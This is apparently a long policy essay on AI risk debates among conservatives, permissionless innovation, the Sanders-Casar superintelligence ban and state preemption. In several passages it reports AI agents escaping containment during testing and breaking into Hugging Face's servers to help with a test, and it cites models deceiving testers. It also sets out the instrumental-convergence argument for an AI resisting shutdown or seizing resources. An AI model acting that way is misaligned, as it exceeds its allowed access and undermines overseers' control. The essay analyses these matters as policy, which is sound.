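Harper is more convincing about impulses than about reasons. People fear, compete and take revenge partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and a language model has no such ancestry. The philosopher Maarten Boudry likewise answers the title question of his *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly treats stories of AI with a will to survive as revealing more about people than about language models.

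Boudry was replying to three biologists and AI scholars who had warned of "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They worried that if AI systems copied themselves with small variations, the copies that were hardest to shut down would be left running, and something like an instinct for survival could appear without anyone designing it. Boudry and Simon Friederich had argued in Philosophical Studies that AI development is closer to the domestication of animals, because people choose which systems to keep and can favour docile ones. But they accepted that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The comparison with domestication helps Harper least here, because he is discussing AI that has escaped human control.

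As for reasons, an agent can have a reason to do harm without any hostility. The standard argument for this goes by the name of instrumental convergence. Drew Clark (no connection with Anthropic's Jack Clark) explained it for a telecommunications news site after joining an online seminar on AI alignment. As Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, presents it, the idea requires only competence aimed at a goal, and no consciousness or wish to dominate. Spelled out, the argument is:

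1. A capable AI system pursues some goal.
2. Almost whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged, acquires resources and improves its own abilities.
3. People may want to switch the system off, change its goal or use the same resources.
4. Therefore the system can have a reason to act against people, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

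Even if certain conduct would be useful to the system, as the second premise holds, the system may not engage in it. A model with a small task and a deadline has little to gain from resisting a shutdown. Drew Clark, who does not fear an AI takeover, also objected to the premise. He preferred Immanuel Kant's rule of never treating people merely as a means to the view of other seminar members, who thought that reasoning about consequences was inevitable and that an agent must therefore always optimize. A machine that reliably followed such a rule would refrain from many useful but harmful actions. However, someone would have to build the rule in, and Harper's argument was supposed to show that AI is safe without it.

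The Hugging Face breach counts against Harper's second premise. The agents had no grudge against Hugging Face, but if METR is right, they broke in because doing so would help them with the test, which is a reason in the ordinary sense. The breach does not show that an AI system would ever have a reason to kill anyone, or that it could.

A sceptical columnist argues in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that the systems in such incidents remain under their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. The point about encouragement is reasonable, since a hacking test encourages systems to hack. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public, which makes it harder to believe that the company was in control of them.

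The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan was no more worried when Yascha Mounk asked him about the breach. In the interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls existential risk from AI a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films, and compares it to an alien landing. Yet he takes the technology seriously and has argued that something like AGI may already exist. His comparison is weak because an AI, unlike aliens, has already broken into a company's servers.

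Kaplan and the columnist have a stronger case about extinction itself, because a computer break-in is far from killing everyone. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with a long history of defence work, examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. All three needed human action, and even with it, anyone attempting them would face severe practical constraints. The Los Angeles Times column also quotes Vermeer's view that forecasts of extinction are better understood as "prophecies", since each depends on assumptions nobody can test. Harper's prediction about uncontrolled AI is no easier to test. The RAND paper states that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", although the columnist treats it as close to a dismissal.

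In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A good argument against the claim in the book's title would not refute Hubinger's estimate, because Hubinger thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive the decade. Harper's colleague Yuval Levin is less sure than Harper. In AEI's *DOGE and the Doomers*, first published in National Review, he wrote of the prediction that AI will kill us all, "Count me dubious, but who knows?"

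### The argument from past panics

Other sceptics say little about how AI systems behave and appeal to the history of alarm about technology. Their inference is:

1. People have met many earlier technologies with predictions of disaster.
2. Those predictions proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. The alarm about superintelligence is a prediction of the same kind.
4. Therefore it is probably false or greatly exaggerated as well.

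In 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* placed fears about chatbots in a recurring cycle, in which trust in a new technology gives way to rising panic, then the fears deflate and people move on. Marc Andreessen, in an essay for his firm a16z, claimed that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis 2026) argues that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were "inevitable" because some people in every political camp dislike the risk and disruption that come with market-driven technology.

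If Pethokoukis is right, people would demand a ban whether or not superintelligence was dangerous, so the demand would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* says that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, and that many critics of AI have argued soberly. It objects to fear appeals and inflated threats that crowd out discussion.

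The history can still count as evidence, but only if the cases are a fair sample. Writers who want to show that alarms are usually false tend to remember the false ones. In the 1920s public health researchers correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people, and in 1974 two chemists correctly warned that the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Most alarms may still have been false, but none of these writers offers a count, so we can only guess how strong the second premise is.

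Some of the past alarms that sceptics like to cite are ones that people acted on. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) compares today's warnings with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs beforehand, so Y2K is not a clear example of a threat that was ignored and proved harmless. Experts still dispute how much of that spending was necessary, since countries that did less also had few failures. The problem is clearer in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which also takes the sceptics' side but lists railways, cars, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA among the technologies that needed a suitable regulatory framework. If those technologies turned out well under regulation, their history can't show that AI would turn out well without it.

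*Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*, in the Washington Examiner, uses what may be the sceptics' best example, nuclear power. Nuclear plants have caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and public fear helped to keep coal plants running. A false alarm can therefore lead to deaths, but the example doesn't help us recognize one in advance. The comparison in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind 2026) is less apt. Covid was a real threat, whatever one thinks of the lockdowns, and it killed more than a million Americans.

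Past predictions of human extinction were bound to look false to us, whatever the odds had been, because only a species that survived can look back at them. The record of failed predictions is therefore much weaker evidence about extinction than about unemployment or moral decay. Sceptics have a stronger case on jobs. In PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), the columnist recalls a prediction that automation would bring 15 percent unemployment, but the economy has more jobs now.

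The third premise, that this alarm is the same kind of prediction, is the hardest to defend. Most panics about media and machines came from outsiders, while Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all worked on the technology they fear. The two arguments also use different comparisons. Ball's chimpanzee argument compares superintelligence to new species that outclass their rivals, which suggests a grim outlook, while the panic argument compares it to new inventions, which suggests a good one. Neither group includes a machine more intelligent than its makers. The history of panics is a sound reason to ask for evidence beyond the alarm itself, but it can't replace that evidence.

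### Whether the people raising the alarm are credible

Several conservative writers turned from the warnings to the credibility of the people giving them. The Townhall column lists forecasts that Amodei got wrong. He suggested in 2024 that superintelligent systems might arrive as early as 2025, and in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within months. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt later put the share at about half. Amodei was more wrong about the timing than about the direction of progress, though. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May. That figure is self-reported and covers only one company, and Amodei's forecast was still too early, but predicting a capability too early is a weak reason to dismiss a warning about danger.

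The column's criticism of Amodei conflicts with its opening complaint that nobody is programming AI with ethical constraints "of any kind". That would be alarming if true, yet the column goes on to compare Amodei to the showman P. T. Barnum for warning about AI.

The suspicion of self-interest fits Amodei better than Coxon, because Anthropic sells AI models and could benefit from rules that slow its rivals. Philip Ball (no connection with Dean Ball) goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* scorns Coxon's presentation as a "Good Samaritan" who gave up a lucrative career. But he did give it up, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said, though he could still be wrong. His three years of work on the early training of models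 qualify him to say how fast they are improving and how the companies behave. That experience is less useful for estimating the odds of extinction, because nobody has a track record of making such estimates.

A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity", Reuters and the Financial Times reported in September. The warning is probably not a publicity stunt, since a prospectus would be an unusual place for one. But it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe, because lawyers use a prospectus to list every danger they can think of.

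Amodei had made part of the sceptics' complaint himself. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought a backlash had been inevitable and that by 2025 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving policy instead.

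### The case for concern on the right

Nicastro doesn't ask his readers to believe that extinction is likely. His argument starts from what conservatives already think:

1. Conservatives want to preserve their values, institutions and way of life, and are wary of swift, radical change from any source.
2. Few developments threaten swifter or more radical change than AI.
3. By their own account, the people building AI are becoming less able to understand and direct its influence.
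4. Therefore conservatives should not dismiss the warnings, and should look for a political response.

He grants that a company about to sell shares deserves hard questions. He also expects the parties to have fixed positions on AI by 2028, probably with Republicans for it and Democrats against. Until then, he thinks, conservatives can still argue the matter on its merits.

Other conservatives disagree with Nicastro about the first premise. In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, a reply to an essay in Compact by the political scientist Gregory Conti, Pethokoukis (2026) objects strongly to the claim that self-described conservatives should oppose advances in AI. American conservatives have often defended the markets that produce radical change, and Nicastro's first two premises alone would also have justified caution about railways and electricity. The third premise distinguishes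 AI from those technologies, since nobody thought that engineers were losing control of the steam engine, and it is also the premise that depends most on trusting the companies.

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which aims to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, he accuses "Big Tech" of censorship and of colluding with the Biden administration, and asks whether conservatives trust it to develop AI without oversight. He fears that AGI could let companies and government work together to track people and silence dissent. He also warns that hostile states or terrorists could use AI to make a new bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions, or to seize control of power and water systems.

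In nearly all of these scenarios, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Steinhauser is therefore worried about misuse, which Harper's argument does not address, because terrorists have motives even if machines do not. Franzen tells his readers not to worry about extinction, but he too is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Someone can therefore entirely reject the idea that humans will lose control of AI and still think advanced AI is very dangerous.

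The historian Niall Ferguson is similarly concerned, but for different reasons. His Hoover working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He says that neither faces meaningful regulation, so only money and physical limits slow them, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Competition makes the safety problem worse even if each company would prefer to be careful, because any company that stops to check a model risks falling behind.

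Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation took catastrophic risk seriously well before the events of 2026. In a 2023 Politico article, he called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety", in which the government would bring the leading AI companies together to work on the problem. Ball, his former colleague there, insisted in his early newsletter that AI carries real dangers and that the near-term ones need close attention, but in later writing he has resisted the conclusion that superintelligence would lead to extinction.

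### Heritage's change of tone

In 2025 the Heritage Foundation appeared to be joining those worried about AI. Dupré, in *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, reports that Wesley Hodges, acting director of Heritage's Center for Technology and the Human Person, said on a May episode of the foundation's podcast that it was "ridiculous" to rely on AI apps without safeguards. By 30 July 2026 the centre had a permanent director, Bret Swanson, who wrote in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026) that new Chinese models should "jolt the U.S. out of its fashionable AI fears". His commentary is much sharper than the survey he had published with Richards the month before, which recommended a middle position on safety.

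Swanson argues that the "safety-ists" overestimate AI's harmful capabilities and underestimate its benefits. He points out that the advanced models people cite as cyber threats have already found and patched thousands of previously unknown software flaws. This is good evidence of benefit but poor evidence that the harmful capabilities are exaggerated, since a model that can find flaws to repair can usually find them for an attacker too.

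Swanson interprets the Hugging Face breach the same way. OpenAI's closed model "broke containment", and Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to repel the attack. He concludes that good AI can counter bad AI and that competition among many providers is often the best regulation. The episode does support wide access to defensive tools. But the defence began after the agents were already inside Hugging Face, and it doesn't explain why a leading American company had failed to contain them. Swanson also wrote almost a month before METR published its findings on how many agents took part.

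Swanson worries most about a partnership between government and the largest AI companies in the name of safety, which he calls "the ultimate threat". He thinks it would entrench one or two firms and repeat the censorship he attributes to social media companies and government. Steinhauser has nearly the same fear but draws the opposite conclusion, that conservatives in office must impose safeguards on the companies.

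The change of director may not explain Heritage's shift, although the dates fit, because Hodges and Swanson were talking about different things and one director could hold both views. The podcast dealt with Meta's chatbots, which the Wall Street Journal had found having sexual conversations with children. Hodges framed the problem as one of parental rights and was not warning about superintelligence. Swanson accepts that AI presents "real challenges" for children and families and says they need addressing.

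Heritage as an institution seems to have opposed broad AI regulation already in 2025. Around the time of the podcast, its lobbying arm, Heritage Action, endorsed the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Dupré found this hypocritical, because the moratorium would have stopped states from writing AI-specific safety rules for the products Hodges was complaining about. The departures from Heritage in December 2025 do not explain much either, since the account of them does not name the technology centre. Swanson's arrival probably accounts for the harsher language about safety advocates, but Heritage opposed broad AI regulation before he was appointed.

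## The case for permissionless innovation

Swanson's claim that competition is often the best regulation is a version of an older argument. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a technology scholar at R Street, who set it out in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book the Mercatus Center first published in 2014. Thierer defines permissionless innovation as the idea that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default." In his view, people should be free to build and sell an invention unless someone can make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and society can deal with any problems as they develop.

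Permissionless innovation still leaves many laws in place. A company that needs no licence to release a chatbot can still face a negligence lawsuit or a fraud prosecution. Thierer objects to requiring innovators to get permission first, but he favours voluntary standards and codes of practice.

Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires innovators to show that a product is safe before they may sell it. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a milder form, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Someone could accept the milder form and still let most technologies go ahead. Thierer allows innovation by default but makes an exception, which in his later writing roughly covers harms that would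 be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether advanced AI falls within the exception.

Applied to AI, the case for the default rests on five claims:

1. People can repair most harms after they occur.
2. Existing law on fraud, liability and discrimination already reaches AI.
3. Delay costs lives and economic growth.
4. Regulators know too little in advance to write good rules.
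5. Licensing favours established companies.

If the claims about repair and existing law are true, waiting is fairly safe. The other three claims are reasons to think acting early would be expensive and often go wrong.

### Repair and existing law

Software is unusually easy to repair. A developer that finds a flaw in a chatbot can change the model for every user overnight, while a carmaker has to recall each car. Courts can also make the developer pay the people it has harmed, which gives other developers a reason to be careful. Corrections and compensation can at least partly resolve many of the complaints about AI so far, such as false statements and unfair screening of job applicants, but they cannot undo the suicides that some parents blame on chatbots.

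Steven Shavell, a legal scholar at Harvard, explained in 1984 that lawsuits do little to deter carelessness if the injurer could never pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. An AI catastrophe could meet both conditions. Even at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in September, OpenAI could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster. If someone made a pathogen with the help of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, investigators might never find that person, and the developer could not take back the copies of the model.

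The claim about existing law is well supported for everyday harms. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and three other federal agencies jointly announced that their powers already covered automated systems. Later that year a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its hiring software had rejected older applicants. That case was easy because the software applied a simple age limit, but bias that a model picks up from its training data is much harder to prove.

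Many governments support the approach. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed the "Carolina Principles" in early September 2026. The principles advise against creating new regulators just for AI and favour the frameworks that already govern each sector. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem." The endorsement is weak evidence that the existing frameworks are good enough.

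Existing laws are hard to apply when nobody meant to do wrong. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the July attack on Hugging Face. A negligence claim would suit the case better, but a court would have to decide what counts as careful testing of AI agents, and there is no agreed standard. The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is the form AI bias usually takes.

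### The cost of delay and the limits of foresight

Some of the best evidence that delay kills people concerns self-driving cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars on the roads when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. They found that the early start could save hundreds of thousands more lives over the following decades, partly because the cars would improve with use. The result depends on each accident being small, so that people can learn from many of them.

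Medicine offers evidence for both sides. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. Patients who might have benefited from the missing drugs never knew about them, so they could not complain. But Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had withheld approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted more evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it.

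Delaying a technology by a year usually postpones its benefits by a year. This does much less harm than losing them altogether, except to people who die in the meantime and never receive them. Advocates of permissionless innovation sometimes overstate the harm of a delay by counting the technology's whole value as lost.

Regulators find it hard to predict how AI will develop. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared. Partly for this reason, Thierer has proposed a "learning period" in which the states would hold off on new AI laws.

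But the companies can't predict very far ahead either. OpenAI knew more about its agents than any official could have, and the agents still escaped. If officials know too little to issue detailed rules, that is also a reason for them to find out more, which they can do without making companies ask for permission. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. This fits Thierer's principle well, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

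### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler, who gave the theory its classic form in 1971, argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. American aviation is a favourite example. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly the main routes between states, and it admitted no new major carriers.

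A licence for AI models could work the same way. The largest developers can pay for lawyers and tests and wait months for an answer, while a start-up may run out of money first. The licensing agency would also need people who understand frontier AI, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies it would license. Sceptics noted that OpenAI was ahead of its rivals when Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023.

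This is a good reason to be careful about licences, but a weaker one than its advocates often suggest. Training a frontier model already costs far more than most start-ups can raise, so a rule that applied only to such models would exclude few firms that could otherwise compete. Companies also lobby for lighter rules when those suit them, as the super PAC backed by OpenAI's president shows. And if firms can capture regulators, they can also capture the financial and medical agencies that permissionless innovation relies on to apply existing law. Licensing is worse in one respect, because a captured licensing agency can keep new competitors out, while a captured enforcement agency only goes easy on existing firms.

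### When the answer changes

How these considerations balance depends on numbers that nobody knows, but made-up numbers can show which ones matter most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that requiring approval for the most capable models would cost $60 billion a year in lost benefits. Without approval, there is some probability *p* each year of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Regulators would miss most of the dangerous models, so approval would prevent only a fifth of such catastrophes. It would then be worth its cost if

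*p* × 0.2 × $10 trillion > $60 billion,

or in other words if *p* were above 3 percent a year. At 1 percent, approval would prevent an expected loss of $20 billion a year at a cost of $60 billion, so permissionless innovation is the better policy. At 5 percent, approval would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion and would be the better policy.

If nobody recovers from the catastrophe, the loss includes the output of every later year. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year. If it would otherwise have continued at that level indefinitely, and each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, the loss comes to about $1,000 trillion, not counting the value of the lives themselves.

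| Illustrative catastrophe | Loss | Expected yearly loss that approval prevents if *p* is 1 percent | *p* above which approval is worth $60 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | $10 trillion | $20 billion | 3 percent |
| Permanent | $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.03 percent |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk works out to roughly 1 percent a year. At that probability, requiring approval is not worthwhile to prevent a recoverable catastrophe, but it is well worth doing to prevent a permanent one. It would be worthwhile even if it prevented only 0.6 percent of permanent catastrophes rather than a fifth.

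An irreversible disaster also removes the chance to learn from it. Congress could respond to a recoverable disaster by requiring approval for later models, as it tightened drug law after thalidomide, but no one could respond to human extinction. An approval rule that turned out to be unnecessary would be easier to undo, although repeal would not bring back people who had died waiting for a treatment it delayed.

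Defenders of permissionless innovation can reasonably reply that if the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any restriction, and that nobody can measure the probability of extinction. If it were one in 100,000 a year, requiring approval would prevent an expected loss of only $2 billion, even if the catastrophe were permanent. The share of catastrophes that approval would prevent is just as uncertain. Requiring approval could even make catastrophe more likely if it pushed development towards less careful companies or, as many of the think tanks argue, gave China the lead.

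Thierer could still be right despite this arithmetic, but he would need a separate argument that the probability is very low or that approval would do almost nothing to reduce it. The good record of permissionless innovation with websites and phone apps can't settle the question for superintelligence, because the harms from those products were mostly recoverable.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

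Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed almost the reverse of Thierer's default. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the Senate bill's introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's office described it as "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

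Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence before introducing their bill. Their early September summary of their plans, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their release at the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Dropping "match" was sensible because the word would have extended the ban to AGI, which Tyler Cowen thinks OpenAI has already built.

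The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and reports that the ban covers owning or funding such systems as well as building them. Read literally, this part of the bill would cover AI that already exists, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face and several current models that researchers have caught deceiving people in tests.

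The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and that the department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The ban on modification would seem to stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. It would also affect small firms that adapt large open-weight models for their customers.

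Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before any public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous ones. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to HK01, other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing it to dissolve and give up its charter.

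Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman responded on 28 September in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They call the bill's interventions some of the most radical in the history of American legislation and expect it to damage growth, competition, national security and free speech. They object to the prison terms, the new department and a pause with no set length. To show what is at stake, they cite a Wall Street Journal report that projects $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

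The most persuasive argument here is that the pause could last for years. Federal departments are rarely fully staffed, so a president or a Senate that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The investment figure is less persuasive because it measures companies' planned spending, and the benefits could be much larger or smaller. Companies could also keep using data centres to run models they had already released, though investors would surely build fewer data centres.

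Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction between this bill and an earlier one. In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a plan to give the public half of the largest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). They argue that a government that restricts AI shrinks the profits it hopes to share, so they suspect the real aim is control. But wanting a technology to develop more slowly is consistent with wanting the public to own part of it. The theory of regulatory capture suggests a better objection to the two bills together, which is that a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever its regulators held back an OpenAI model.

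Sanders and Casar begin with the summer's incidents, which include the attack on Hugging Face and cases disclosed by Anthropic and Meta in which, according to MeriTalk, their models got into other organizations' systems. Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office added that the companies had promised to pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Some people in the industry agree with him. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

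Casar overstated his case when he told Roll Call that letting companies follow their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Makers of drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors need government approval, but makers of most software and machinery do not. He is right that governments usually require approval where a single failure could kill many people, and this is the sponsors' most important reply to Thierer. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

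On Thierer's principle, the bill's pause is much harder to defend than its ban on systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. Such a system would cause just the kind of harm that his exception describes, if anyone could build it, though he could still say that nobody has made a compelling case that one is coming or that a ban would work. The pause would cover models no more powerful than GPT-4, which hundreds of millions of people have used without catastrophe. It would also cost more than an approval rule. If it cost $600 billion a year in the illustrative example, ten times as much as approval, and prevented the same share of catastrophes, *p* would have to exceed 0.3 percent to justify the pause if the catastrophe were permanent, and 30 percent if it were recoverable.

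Even Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI wants conservatives to impose safeguards on AI companies, did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that he wanted a more measured approach.

The bill was still in committee in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. HK01 reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House backers, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Trump could veto both, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

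### Regulating uses instead of models

Someone who rejects both the bill and a pure form of permissionless innovation might regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can draft a birthday message, read an X-ray or assess a loan, and the risks of these uses differ enormously. Medical and bank regulators already understand the harm done by wrong diagnoses and unfair lending, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will try. Rules on uses also let start-ups build models without a licence, which reduces the risk of regulatory capture.

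Bronwyn Howell of AEI takes a weaker position. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, which AEI published on 4 December, Howell (2026) argues that managing the risks in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. She writes that developers cannot manage all the risks alone and that nobody should expect them to. This is very plausible, since a hospital can misuse a good model in ways that no test by the developer would prevent. But the importance of managing risks in each industry is not a reason to leave frontier models unregulated.

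The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the stronger claim that governments should regulate uses and not models. The agents escaped during testing, when no hospital, bank or other customer was using them, so rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have applied. Such rules also would not apply if a thief copied a model from a developer's servers before its release, or if a developer lost control of a model it used only for its own research.

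A defender of the stronger claim could reply that testing is a use, and that the government could set rules for how companies test, such as requiring them to cut test systems off from the internet and report any escape. Those would be good rules, but they would amount to regulating models. They would apply to AI developers because of the models they build, and officials would have to decide which models were capable enough to need them.

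The Sanders-Casar bill's main permanent control on advanced AI is approval before public release, which would also come too late to prevent a model from escaping during testing. The bill's requirement that developers submit plans before they start work would apply in time. So would a much narrower law that set a standard for containing models during tests and had government inspectors or third-party auditors check compliance.

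## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Thierer and many other free-market scholars want Congress to override at least some state AI laws, because permissionless innovation would mean little if any state could still require permission. Many social conservatives and Republican state officials want Congress to leave the states alone, and they helped defeat preemption twice in 2025.

### How preemption works

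Congress can preempt state laws because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law.

The effect of preemption depends on what federal rules, if any, replace the state laws. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents within 15 days, and Congress passes a law that allows 30. If the federal rule is a floor, states may set stricter rules, and the 15-day deadline stays in force. If it is a ceiling, the state deadline is preempted and developers have 30 days. Under a moratorium with no federal rules, the state deadline is preempted and developers don't have to report accidents.

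Congress has sometimes preempted state law in order to deregulate. In 1978 it stopped the states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and gave up much of its own control over them too. But *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Congress left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The institute's analyst found no precedent for preempting nearly all state rules on a technology and replacing them with nothing. That doesn't prove the idea is bad, but the analyst has a better argument against it, which is that nobody could have sensibly divided the regulation of electricity between Washington and the states five or ten years after its invention, because nobody knew yet what the problems would be.

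Most preemption proposals spare "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. They would spare a fraud statute but not a law on frontier AI developers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It forbids the unauthorized copying of a musician's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because AI had made copying easy. The institute found almost no relevant case law, so companies and states might have to wait years for courts to decide which laws survive.

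### The learning period

Thierer set out his proposed moratorium in 2024, in R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Colorado had just passed a broad law on AI discrimination, and legislators across the country had proposed more than 700 AI measures. The moratorium would block new licensing schemes, any new general-purpose AI regulator and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. It would limit the federal government as well as the states. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, and states would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement.

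Thierer wanted to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and legislators time to find out which problems needed new rules. The journalist Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, replied that legislators would learn more from fifty states trying different rules than from a pause. This argument is strong for rules on the use of AI, such as bans on deepfakes in political campaigns, where one state's mistake does little harm elsewhere, but weaker for rules on how companies build models, because a company usually sells the same model everywhere. Lichfield accepts a moratorium on such model-building rules.

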